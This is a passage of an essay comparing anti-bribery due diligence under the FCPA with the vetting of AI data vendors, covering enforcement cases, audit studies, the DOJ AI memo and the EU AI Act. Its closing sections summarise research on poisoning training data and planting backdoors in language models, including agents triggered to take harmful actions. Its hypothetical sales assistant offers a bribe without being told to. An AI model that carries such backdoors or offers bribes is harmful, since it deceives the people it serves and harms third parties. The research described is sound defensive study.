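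The DOJ and the SEC declined to take enforcement action against the institution, while the executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the FCPA's internal control provisions. The vetting did not prevent the corruption, but it seems to have helped protect the institution from the consequences. A company that has trained an AI model on bad data, however, cannot repair the model by showing that it vetted the vendor carefully.

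### Years of commissions

The French bank and the US investment firm in the Libyan case hired the same sales agent repeatedly, so they had several chances to check the agent again. The DOJ and SEC do not say in their short account whether the companies did so or how much their staff knew, so any claim about what a re-check would have found is partly a guess.

The commissions may not have looked strange as a percentage. They came to $90 million, about 2.5% of the $3.66 billion that the Libyan institutions placed with the two firms, which is less than the 3% success fee in the Company A example. A reviewer who only compared rates might have approved them, but one who asked what work could be worth $90 million, and wanted to see reports and expenses, would have had a better chance of detecting the bribery. The best evidence was probably in the agent's own accounts, because the agent paid the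 bribes with money the firms had already paid out. The firms could have seen those accounts only by using audit rights.

Sometimes a much simpler check would have been enough. The DOJ and the SEC also describe a Swedish telecommunications company that paid millions of dollars to third parties, partly to cover trips for Chinese officials. The trips were supposedly for training at the company's facilities, but they included a luxury Caribbean cruise and visits to Las Vegas, where the company had no facilities. Anyone who compared the destinations with a list of the company's facilities could have spotted the problem without investigating the third parties further. The scheme began in the 1990s and continued until at least 2013.

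A re-check would have been least useful at a publicly traded energy company in the Netherlands. Between 1996 and 2012, the company regularly hired sales agents to bribe officials in at least five countries: Brazil, Angola, Equatorial Guinea, Kazakhstan and Iraq. It paid the agents at least $180 million in commissions and made at least $2.8 billion in profits. The company, its US subsidiary, its former chief executive and a sales and marketing executive all admitted violating the FCPA.

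This company hired its agents to pay bribes, and at least some of the people in charge already knew. Due diligence is meant to help a company learn about outsiders. An annual review would have given the company about sixteen chances to discover the bribes, but it could have stopped the payments only if it reached someone who had the power to act and was not involved in the scheme, such as an independent director.

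Senior involvement of this kind is common in the cases that authorities catch. WealthBriefingAsia reported that management-level employees paid or authorized the bribe in 41% of the OECD's cases, and that the chief executive was involved in 12%. Better background checks on agents would do little to prevent bribery by either group.

Due diligence can also find corruption without stopping it. According to the DOJ and the SEC, a California company learned through due diligence that corrupt payments had helped a joint venture win business, before it acquired a majority interest in the venture. It then only half-implemented its internal controls, because it did not want to "choke the sales engine" or distract its salespeople. The payments continued, and the company was liable for violating the FCPA's accounting provisions. Another company found corruption at a business it was buying. It made sure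 the authorities were told, cooperated with the investigation, and brought the business under its own compliance program. The DOJ and the SEC took no action against it. Both examples involve acquisitions rather than agents, but they are the clearest cases of due diligence finding corruption, and in both the outcome then depended on whether the buyer was willing to lose some sales.

### Who pays the inspector

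A proper test of re-checks would compare companies that keep monitoring their third parties with similar companies that don't, and measure how much bribery followed. Neither the enforcement statistics nor the official case summaries make this comparison. The closest evidence comes from inspections of pollution and factory conditions, which are much easier to observe than bribes.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator an annual report. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their certification for false reporting,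 and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that many auditors were not taking all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, went into a new system with four changes:

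- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. The pattern was especially clear for particulate matter (soot and dust). Auditors reported 73% of these readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

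The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. It also led plants to cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. A background check would have found the same history and owners in both cases. This is a problem for any vetting that treats honesty as a fixed trait, to be established before hiring and confirmed occasionally.

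Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. One reason for caution is that Gujarat's regulator imposed serious penalties. In the year before the study, it disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. A plant that expected no penalty would have had less reason to cut pollution after an honest report.

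FCPA due diligence avoids the worst of the conflict of interest when the hiring company picks and pays the investigator, but not when the company relies on an annual certification, in which the third party reports on itself. AI buyers who accept a supplier's security certificates have a similar problem, because the supplier typically chooses and pays the auditor. LiteLLM's certificates show how much can depend on a firm that the buyer did not choose.

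A company could copy the repeat visits by having a second team reinvestigate a random fifth of its third-party files, without telling the first team which ones. That should catch lazy work and invented answers. It would be less reliable at catching bribes, because no instrument measures them and two honest teams could both miss the same hidden owner. A second team vetting a dataset or a model could at least repeat the first team's tests.

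### When the same auditor comes back

Gujarat's auditors had a financial reason to slant their reports. Familiarity may have a similar, smaller effect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditing companies carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on matters such as child labor, wages, working hours and safety.

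The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. A team that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer, or about 6.2. When the supplier or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, the team recorded 8% fewer, or about 5.9. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many audits it had already had, so improvement over time does not fully explain the 4% gap.

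Nobody repeated these audits independently, so the true number of violations is unknown. A returning auditor may concentrate on whatever seemed important last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. In the worst case, familiarity makes it easier to offer a bribe. Short and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The effect is small enough that some buyers may accept it. Several managers at auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same person back can make an audit faster and therefore cheaper.

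The number of violations also fell with each successive audit, whoever conducted it. Compared with the first audit, the second recorded an average of 0.9 fewer violations, the third 2.2 fewer, and the fourth 2.8 fewer. This is the study's most encouraging evidence for re-checks if factories were fixing what the auditors found, but they may also have learned what auditors look for and how to hide it. In a related paper, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) still considered it unclear whether corporate codes and monitoring could raise labor standards, and looked for the conditions that made improvement more likely.

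Even a recent check can be badly wrong. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, as Short and colleagues recount. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of them. More frequent audits might not have helped, since the factory had just had one.

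Short and colleagues recommend that buyers ask auditing firms to rotate their staff. Rotation alone may not help much, because auditing firms in Gujarat already faced a three-year limit and still filed false reports. Training also seems to help. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the auditing company's courses recorded about one more violation per audit. Surprise visits found only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

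A compliance officer who sends the same agent the same questionnaire every year is in much the same position as the returning auditor. Giving the file to a colleague would take little effort.

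## What makes companies do these checks, and does AI have an equivalent?

Investigators, audits and lost sales cost a company more than giving a file to a colleague, so it needs a reason to accept them. The polluting plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could cut off their utilities. Prosecutors can charge companies subject to the FCPA for bribes that other people paid on their behalf, and are more lenient with a company whose compliance program works.

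### Liability and leniency

A case from July 2026 shows both pressures. The Scoular Company, an agricultural supplier in Nebraska, sent corn and other products by train into Mexico, where inspectors checked the shipments for dirt and other impurities. According to the Department of Justice's press release, *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, Scoular authorized several customs brokers to bribe the inspectors between 2013 and 2019. The brokers paid about $2,000 per train and billed Scoular for "reinspection fees". The bribes Scoular authorized totaled more than $400,000, and it avoided more than $6.5 million in fees and other costs.

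Using brokers did not protect Scoular, because its own employees had directed the payments. The DOJ charged it with conspiring to violate the FCPA, but agreed to drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Scoular agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $9,769,521 and forfeit another $414,351. One of the brokers, Carlos Alvelais, received 18 months in prison, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Agricultural Company Enters Into $10M FCPA Resolution Involving Corrupt Reinspection Fees* (2026).

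Scoular's penalty was 25% below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range, which was about $13 million, so the discount saved it roughly $3.3 million. The DOJ gave the discount for cooperation and for reforms, several of which concerned third parties. Scoular had stopped using brokers associated with the reinspection fees, improved its risk-based screening and approval of third parties, and put audit rights into their contracts. Nobody outside the DOJ can tell how much of the $3.3 million was for vetting. Scoular also made these improvements after the bribes, so the discount is weaker evidence that prosecutors reward good vetting from the start.

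A company can get much more lenient treatment by reporting its own crime. In March 2026 the DOJ adopted a single department-wide enforcement policy with three levels of leniency. The first two columns below follow accounts by the National Law Review and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The last column illustrates the discounts by applying them to the bottom of Scoular's range.

| What the company did | Outcome | Criminal penalty on Scoular's range |
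|---|---|---|
| Properly reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem, with no aggravating factors | The DOJ declines to prosecute | None |
| Cooperated and fixed the problem, but its self-report fell short of the definition or there were aggravating factors | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no independent monitor, and 50–75% off | About $3.3 million to $6.5 million |
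| Did not qualify for either of the above | Prosecutors choose the form of the settlement and can take off at most 50% | About $6.5 million or more (Scoular's was $9.8 million) |

To count as self-reporting, a company must come forward before the department knows about the misconduct, among other conditions. A company that audits its brokers every year has a chance of finding and reporting a bribe before prosecutors discover it. Re-checks therefore have a financial value, although the policy doesn't say so.

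The fine alone would still be a weak deterrent. Scoular paid about $400,000 in bribes to avoid about $6.5 million in costs, a gain of roughly $6.1 million, and later had to pay about $10.2 million. On those figures, a company that cared only about money would expect to break even if its chance of being caught were 60%, and the real chance is probably far lower. The calculation omits lawyers' fees, lost business and the risk of prison, which probably matter more than the fine to the people who decide whether to pay for due diligence.

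More vetting would have done little good while insiders approved the payments, as with the Dutch energy company that hired agents to pay its bribes. Paul, Weiss quotes a 2015 email in which one of Alvelais's staff told a Scoular employee that a train found to contain soil "has been released and will not have delays", and that the bill would include $2,000 "by this issue". Anyone outside the scheme who read that bill would have had good reason to ask what the $2,000 was for. In 2023, four years after the period covered by the legal charge, a Scoular employee confirmed that Alvelais would continue as the company's broker. That would have been a natural time for a re-check.

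### From the 2025 pause to the cases of 2026

The pressure from prosecutors eased abruptly in February 2025. On February 5, Attorney General Pam Bondi told them to "shift focus away" from FCPA investigations unconnected to drug cartels or other transnational criminal organizations, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *DOJ Issues Flurry of New Directives*. Five days later, President Trump ordered a pause in FCPA enforcement.

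Lawyers disagreed about what companies should conclude. Stradley Ronon thought companies might have less incentive to enforce their anti-bribery policies and might feel pressure to pay bribes to stay competitive. NYU's *President Trump and Attorney General Bondi Announce Significant Shift in FCPA* (2025) warned that companies might take more risks and later face enforcement by other authorities or the DOJ itself. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a bribe paid in March 2025 could still lead to an indictment in early 2030, under a different president.

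The pause ended on June 9, 2025, when the DOJ issued new guidelines. One "primary consideration" in deciding whether to pursue a case is now whether the alleged misconduct is linked to a cartel or another transnational criminal organization. The link can be that the company used the organization's money launderers, or that the officials involved had taken bribes from the organization. Miller & Chevalier's *Crossing Borders* (2026) notes that the guidelines also prioritize cases that protect fair opportunities for US companies. A company that uses bribes to beat an American competitor could therefore still face prosecution, even if no cartel is involved.

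Few companies have faced action since. Gibson Dunn counted six enforcement actions for 2025. The first corporate resolution of 2026 came in March, when the DOJ declined to prosecute Balt SAS, a French medical device company. Scoular's was the second, and the first that year in which the DOJ did anything other than decline to prosecute.

The Scoular case barely fits the new priorities. The DOJ found during its investigation that some of the bribe money had benefited people associated with a cartel, and it listed this among its reasons for the resolution, though it acknowledged that Scoular did not know. According to Paul, Weiss, the charging documents do not mention cartels. The company was liable because it had authorized bribes to Mexican officials. The cartel link therefore seems to have affected the decision to bring the case, but not the offense itself.

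The case was otherwise ordinary, with "all the hallmarks of a standard FCPA resolution", according to Davis Polk's *DOJ’s most recent FCPA case sheds light on enforcement trends* (2026). Miller & Chevalier report that Scoular's compliance commitments closely follow the department's standard language and include no measures aimed specifically at cartels. Prosecutors' expectations for companies' third-party checks have changed much less than the number of cases.

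Individuals still risk prosecution too. In October 2026, two former executives pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the FCPA, and a judge refused to overturn a former investment banker's conviction in a Ghanaian bribery case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). One of the executives, Charles Finkel, took part in a scheme that sent more than $14 million to a Brazilian tax official through more than 70 payments from Finkel's consulting company to one owned by the official's wife. The DOJ announced charges against the other, Jald Jensen, in 2013, and he was arrested in Panama in May 2026. These cases show that an employee who pays a bribe can still face prosecution years later, but they began well before the pause, so they don't show how many new investigations the DOJ is opening.

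In March, Nephew (2026) judged in *A Year Later* that the pause and staffing cuts had weakened US anti-corruption enforcement. The Scoular settlement came later, but one settlement is not enough to overturn that judgment. In October, Tysen Duva, the head of the DOJ's Criminal Division, told a conference on third-party risk that it was critically important for boards to approve ample resources for compliance (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*), but a speech is weaker evidence of enforcement than a prosecution. The pressure on companies seems weaker than before 2025, and it falls more heavily on those that operate where cartels are strong.

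The pause could in principle have shown how much due diligence depends on fear of prosecution. If companies had cut their checks in the spring of 2025 and restored them after June, fear would look like the main cause. Testing this would require figures for the same companies before, during and after the pause, which a single survey taken during it, such as GAN Integrity's, cannot provide.

### The Justice Department's AI memo

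On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Justice Department calls AI "Super Intelligence" because the president ordered federal agencies in September to use that name. The memo also applies to companies without the most advanced models because, as Robinson points out, the legal definition behind the new name is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

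Prosecutors will want to know what a company's AI is authorized to do, who is responsible for overseeing it, what tools the company uses to track risks, and how managers learn about incidents and respond to them. They will also ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the system, what warnings they received and what the system did. Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. If the deal later turns out to be criminal, the logs may be the only record of what happened. A company cannot satisfy prosecutors just by limiting the system's permissions and instructing it to "follow the law".

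The memo touches on outside suppliers in at least two places. It asks prosecutors to consider whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and third parties. It also tells them to examine "zero data retention", in which the model's provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. A hospital might choose this to protect patients' privacy. Prosecutors would ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the hospital had kept other evidence.

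Both points are about records of what an AI system did, not about how a buyer chose a data vendor or tested the vendor's latest dataset. But a buyer that wants to reconstruct what happened on a supplier's servers will need a contractual right to the supplier's logs. This is a form of audit right, and the buyer would have to negotiate it before anything went wrong.

The DOJ's *Evaluation* still has the more detailed questions about vendors, and a prosecutor investigating an AI company could draw on both documents. The *Evaluation* already covered some AI risks. Its September 2024 update told prosecutors to ask about human involvement and whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024).

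#### Unplanned behavior and willful blindness

Using AI does not change what prosecutors must prove. Unexpected behavior by a system does not by itself make anyone criminally liable. Employees who took part in a crime are still liable if they had the state of mind the offense requires, which for some offenses can include willful blindness.

Suppose a medical software company hires an outside fine-tuner to build a sales assistant, and the assistant, without being told to, offers a gift to the purchasing manager of a foreign state hospital. Under the memo's approach, the unplanned offer alone would not make the company guilty of bribery. Now suppose an engineer finds several more such offers in the logs, and the head of sales tells the team to stop reading the logs. That looks much more like willful blindness, and the company would struggle to claim that it didn't expect the next offer.

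Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient, but that does not by itself prove that anyone had a guilty mind, except under a few statutes such as the Bank Secrecy Act. They may also credit a program that focused on the right risks even if it failed to prevent a crime. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that detection followed by timely repair and self-reporting "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively". This would give a company the same reason to find problems early as the March enforcement policy does.

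#### No new duties

The memo "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular technology, test, record or compliance structure. The Department of Justice also says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI, and its task force may revise the guidance as the technology changes. When the department announced the memo, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, encouraged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing (Department of Justice, 2026).

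AI companies have therefore received something like the second FCPA pressure, the chance to earn credit for a good compliance program, without much of the first. That credit helps only a company that prosecutors are already investigating. An app developer that buys badly labeled hospital records has usually committed no crime, so prosecutors would never review its vetting.

### What European law asks of buyers

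The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to filling this gap. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, whether it developed the system itself or had someone else develop it. If an app developer pays a fine-tuner to build a model and sells the result under its own brand, the app developer is normally the provider, and outsourcing the work does not free it from these duties.

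The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the provider must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Its data management practices must also be suitable and cover how the data was collected and where it came from. These requirements apply whether or not the provider knew that a vendor's data was bad, so in this respect they go further than the FCPA's "knowing" clause. The maximum fine for most large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

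Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This is similar to an FCPA audit clause, except that the law itself requires the contract. The requirement does not apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. A library like LiteLLM would probably be exempt, though an attack on such a library put Mercor's data at risk.

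A firm further down the chain can also become the provider of someone else's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses a lower-risk system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruiter that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants becomes responsible for a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate and share the necessary information, unless that provider had clearly ruled out such uses.

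#### Modifying a general-purpose model

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Customers of a firm that fine-tunes such a model will want to know how much the firm can change it before taking on these duties itself.

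The European Commission set a rule of thumb in its 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. A firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which developers measure training, the threshold is 10²⁴. A firm that fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ operations would use only a thousandth of the threshold and would not become the modified model's provider.

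Firms that modify a model often don't know how much computing power was used to train the original. If they cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A firm that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own modification, including any new training data.

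The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the effort put into a modification, so a small amount of bad training data could change how a model behaves without coming anywhere near the threshold. The Commission itself expected few modifications to qualify at the time. The rule therefore puts little pressure on most buyers of fine-tuning to check the work, although the high-risk rules may still apply to the finished product.

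#### When the duties apply

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, and August 2, 2027 for those covering AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than December 2, 2027 and the second to no later than August 2, 2028, so a buyer should not plan around the dates in the 2024 text.

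### Would companies check without the threat of prosecution?

A serious objection to using FCPA due diligence as a model is that AI buyers may not face the legal liability that motivates it. A company that knowingly funds an agent's bribe commits a crime, and many of its checks exist to avoid that. A buyer that trains a model on a vendor's bad data may face no liability, especially in the United States. A patient harmed by the model could sue, but would have to show what caused the harm, and as Hopkins and colleagues point out, nobody can work out a model's origins from its behavior alone. Without liability, buyers could easily reduce a two-stage process to a questionnaire and ignore the answers.

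The objection overlooks that bad data, unlike a bribe, often hurts the buyer first. A bribe usually benefits the company that pays it, at least until someone finds out, so the law has to give companies a reason to stop. If a vendor mislabels a tenth of its hospital records, the buyer ends up with a worse product and may lose sales, so it would want to test the data even if no law required testing.

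Self-interest won't make a buyer check its supplier when the buyer gains from the problem or when the harm falls on someone else. A vendor that copies records without permission can sell them cheaply, and a buyer who doesn't ask where they came from saves money. A model may also work well for most patients but poorly for a small group whom the developer never hears from. In both cases the buyer is more like a company with a corrupt agent, and it needs outside pressure to check.

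**Customers** can supply some of the pressure. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and Google reportedly planned to leave Scale AI when Meta bought a stake in it. Both cases give data vendors good reason to worry about losing customers. But these were very large customers reacting to public news, and customers can't react to problems that nobody has discovered.

**Contracts** can reach further down the supply chain. A hospital that buys the app could require its developer to vet every data vendor and to pay for any harm that bad data causes, whether or not the developer knew about it. That is stricter than the FCPA on paper, but its effect depends largely on the limits in the contract and on whether the other side can pay. If a vendor charges $400,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees, and retraining the model costs the developer $5 million, the developer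 would recover 8% of its loss. It would then have a good reason to test the data before training, but only if it expected to notice the problem eventually.

Other laws cover some of the cases that self-interest misses. The US trade secret theft statute applies to anyone who buys a trade secret knowing it was stolen and intending to benefit someone other than the owner. A developer offered a rival's confidential dataset at a suspiciously low price is in a similar position to a company with a well-connected consultant. The FCPA comparison works well here because the question is again what the buyer knew about the seller.

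For companies that sell to the government, the False Claims Act may matter more, and Robinson notes that the December memo cites it. The law lets the government recover money from those who knowingly submit false claims for payment, and it counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. A developer that falsely assures a veterans' hospital that it has licensed all its training data, without having checked, could be liable even if it never suspected its vendor. That carelessness would not be enough for liability under the FCPA's anti-bribery provisions.

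The EU is also extending product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain harms from defective products, including AI systems, without proof of fault. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. Injured people still have to prove the defect and the harm, although courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. A manufacturer can be liable even when the defect comes from a component another firm supplied.

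This kind of liability would encourage different checks than the FCPA does. A thorough vetting file helps a company accused of knowing about a bribe, but it is much less useful to a manufacturer that is liable regardless of fault, because the question is whether the product was defective. The manufacturer has more reason to spend money on testing the data and the model.

The gap is therefore widest for a small US developer that sells to consumers, because its suppliers' mistakes mainly harm other people and are hard to trace. Neither the December memo nor the threat of losing a large customer gives that developer much reason to recheck its suppliers. Developers have much more to lose if they sell high-risk systems in Europe or software to the US government, or if their customers write strict contracts. Unlike FCPA enforcement, those contracts would still apply if the Justice Department changed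 its priorities.

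## What can go wrong at a data vendor after the initial check?

A buyer with a contractual right to check a data vendor again still has to know what might have changed. The vendor may have a new owner, new subcontractors, weaker security or worse labor practices. The data can also change without any change at the vendor. Companies developed FCPA due diligence to investigate people and firms, so it should be better suited to checking a new owner than a new version of a dataset.

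### Meta's stake in Scale AI

After Meta bought into Scale AI in June 2025, Scale's customers worried that Meta might gain what OODA Loop called "new visibility" into their work. A vendor that labels data for an AI company learns a lot about what that company is trying to teach its models. The investment probably didn't immediately make Scale's data any worse.

The stake cost Meta around $15 billion and valued Scale at more than $29 billion, Axios reported. Alexandr Wang, the Scale chief executive whom Meta hired, kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune, and told staff he would take a few of them with him. This meant that a member of Scale's board was working for one of the main competitors of Scale's customers.

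Çelebi (2025), in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake*, noted that Google had reportedly planned to pay Scale $200 million that year. Google had already talked to Scale's rivals about moving much of the work. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

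These reactions are uneven evidence of the deal's effects. Unnamed sources reported Google's plan, though the timing makes the deal a likely reason for it. OpenAI's exit is better documented, but it had begun before the deal.

A routine re-check could easily have missed the problem. If a buyer's questionnaire had asked whether control of the company had changed, Scale could truthfully have answered no, because Meta held less than half the shares and its shares carried no votes. The official in the Shanghai case also owned just under half of the entity used for the corrupt payments. A data buyer would do better to ask who can see its projects, who sits on the vendor's board, and which of the vendor's staff have left for a competitor. FCPA investigators ask similar questions about a consultant's associations.

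### Mercor after the breach

After the March 2026 breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company, but OpenAI kept its current projects going while it investigated, according to The Next Web (2026). The Next Web and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) both cite the magazine WIRED for Meta's pause, so they do not confirm each other.

The AI companies were worried about their training methods as well as their datasets. Mercor worked for several of them at once, so the intruders may have learned how each one selected data, instructed labelers and planned its training. Nolan reported that the extortion gang Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

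The contractors also had complaints. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, counts at least seven class actions and describes exposed biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor broke privacy and labor laws in how it monitored its workers and collected and shared information about them. These claims are unproven, but a customer that had asked about working conditions before the breach might have learned about the screenshots, and could have asked why Mercor needed to keep them.

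By July, Mercor had lost its work with Meta because of the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Yet Mercor told investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from the previous October, and its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The talks were at an early stage and might have come to nothing, but they suggest that a vendor can lose a very large customer over security and still attract investors, and that the fear of losing customers is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

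Mercor also bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up in which Mercor's chief executive had invested. Nothing suggests that Deeptune was a bad purchase, but a customer that had finished re-vetting Mercor in June would have had another company's staff and systems to check in July, and a possible conflict of interest to ask about.

### A list of web addresses

Some datasets can change without anyone at the vendor doing anything. A large image dataset may take up hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems, so its maintainer may publish only a list of the images' web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads whatever is at each address that day.

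*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that when a dataset links to images on the web, the person who trains on it may see different images from the person who reviewed it. Website owners sometimes let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys the name next can put anything at the old address. In 2022 the researchers examined ten such datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on lapsed domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. They estimated that someone could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for about $60.

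A dataset's list of web addresses can be out of date on the day it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its addresses had already lapsed when its maintainers released it in August 2022. People also kept downloading from older lists. Researchers bought a few of the lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have tampered with.

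They found no evidence that anyone had done so. When they compared the original LAION-400M, a dataset of about 408 million images, with a copy they downloaded nine months later, about 183 million images (roughly 45%) had changed noticeably. They looked at a few thousand of the websites involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious. Website owners routinely resize pictures, redesign pages and sell domains. A buyer who treats every change as a red flag would therefore have millions of changes to investigate and, on this evidence, might find no attacks.

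Some website owners who object to AI companies' use of their work now run tools that feed nonsense or subtly wrong text and code to the programs that collect training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three of these tools and found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset ready for training. Those numbers are tiny for archives of that size, and finding a document in a dataset does not show that it harmed a model. But a vendor that buys or collects web data could now pass on sabotaged data without knowing it.

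In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting unwanted text in the public comment sections of websites. About 0.13% of attempts would have ended up in a training set. The rest would have failed because most pages had no comments, or because extraction and filtering software would have dropped the page or the comment. The researchers still considered 0.13% worrying, since it would affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to a typical training set.

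### The study of 250 planted documents

The risk from a few bad documents depends on how many it takes to change a model. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models would be harder to tamper with because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

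The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

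The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what most buyers of specialist data do. When they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of bad examples still largely determined whether the model learned the hidden behavior. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found one fine-tuning setting where the share of bad data mattered more than the count. The paper recommends combining provenance records with audits of the trained model.

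Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. A model that sometimes produces gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. They also did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

Two studies from 2026 tested this, with different results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the pretraining data that were meant to make an AI agent take a harmful action under particular circumstances, then trained the models further on clean data only. The behavior survived, and was stronger in larger models. In the most successful setup, the 4-billion-parameter model took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries on about 93% of test requests, compared with only 13% for the 600-million-parameter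 model. The planted documents made up 0.1% of the training data in these runs, a far larger share than in the 2025 study. The largest model still showed some effect when that share was 200 times smaller.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They tried to make models prefer one company to another, and later training removed more of that preference from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies may differ because clean training contains many ordinary questions and answers that can weaken a general preference, whereas a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances may never come up and so goes uncorrected. The studies also used models of different sizes, and neither included a model as large as today's leading ones.

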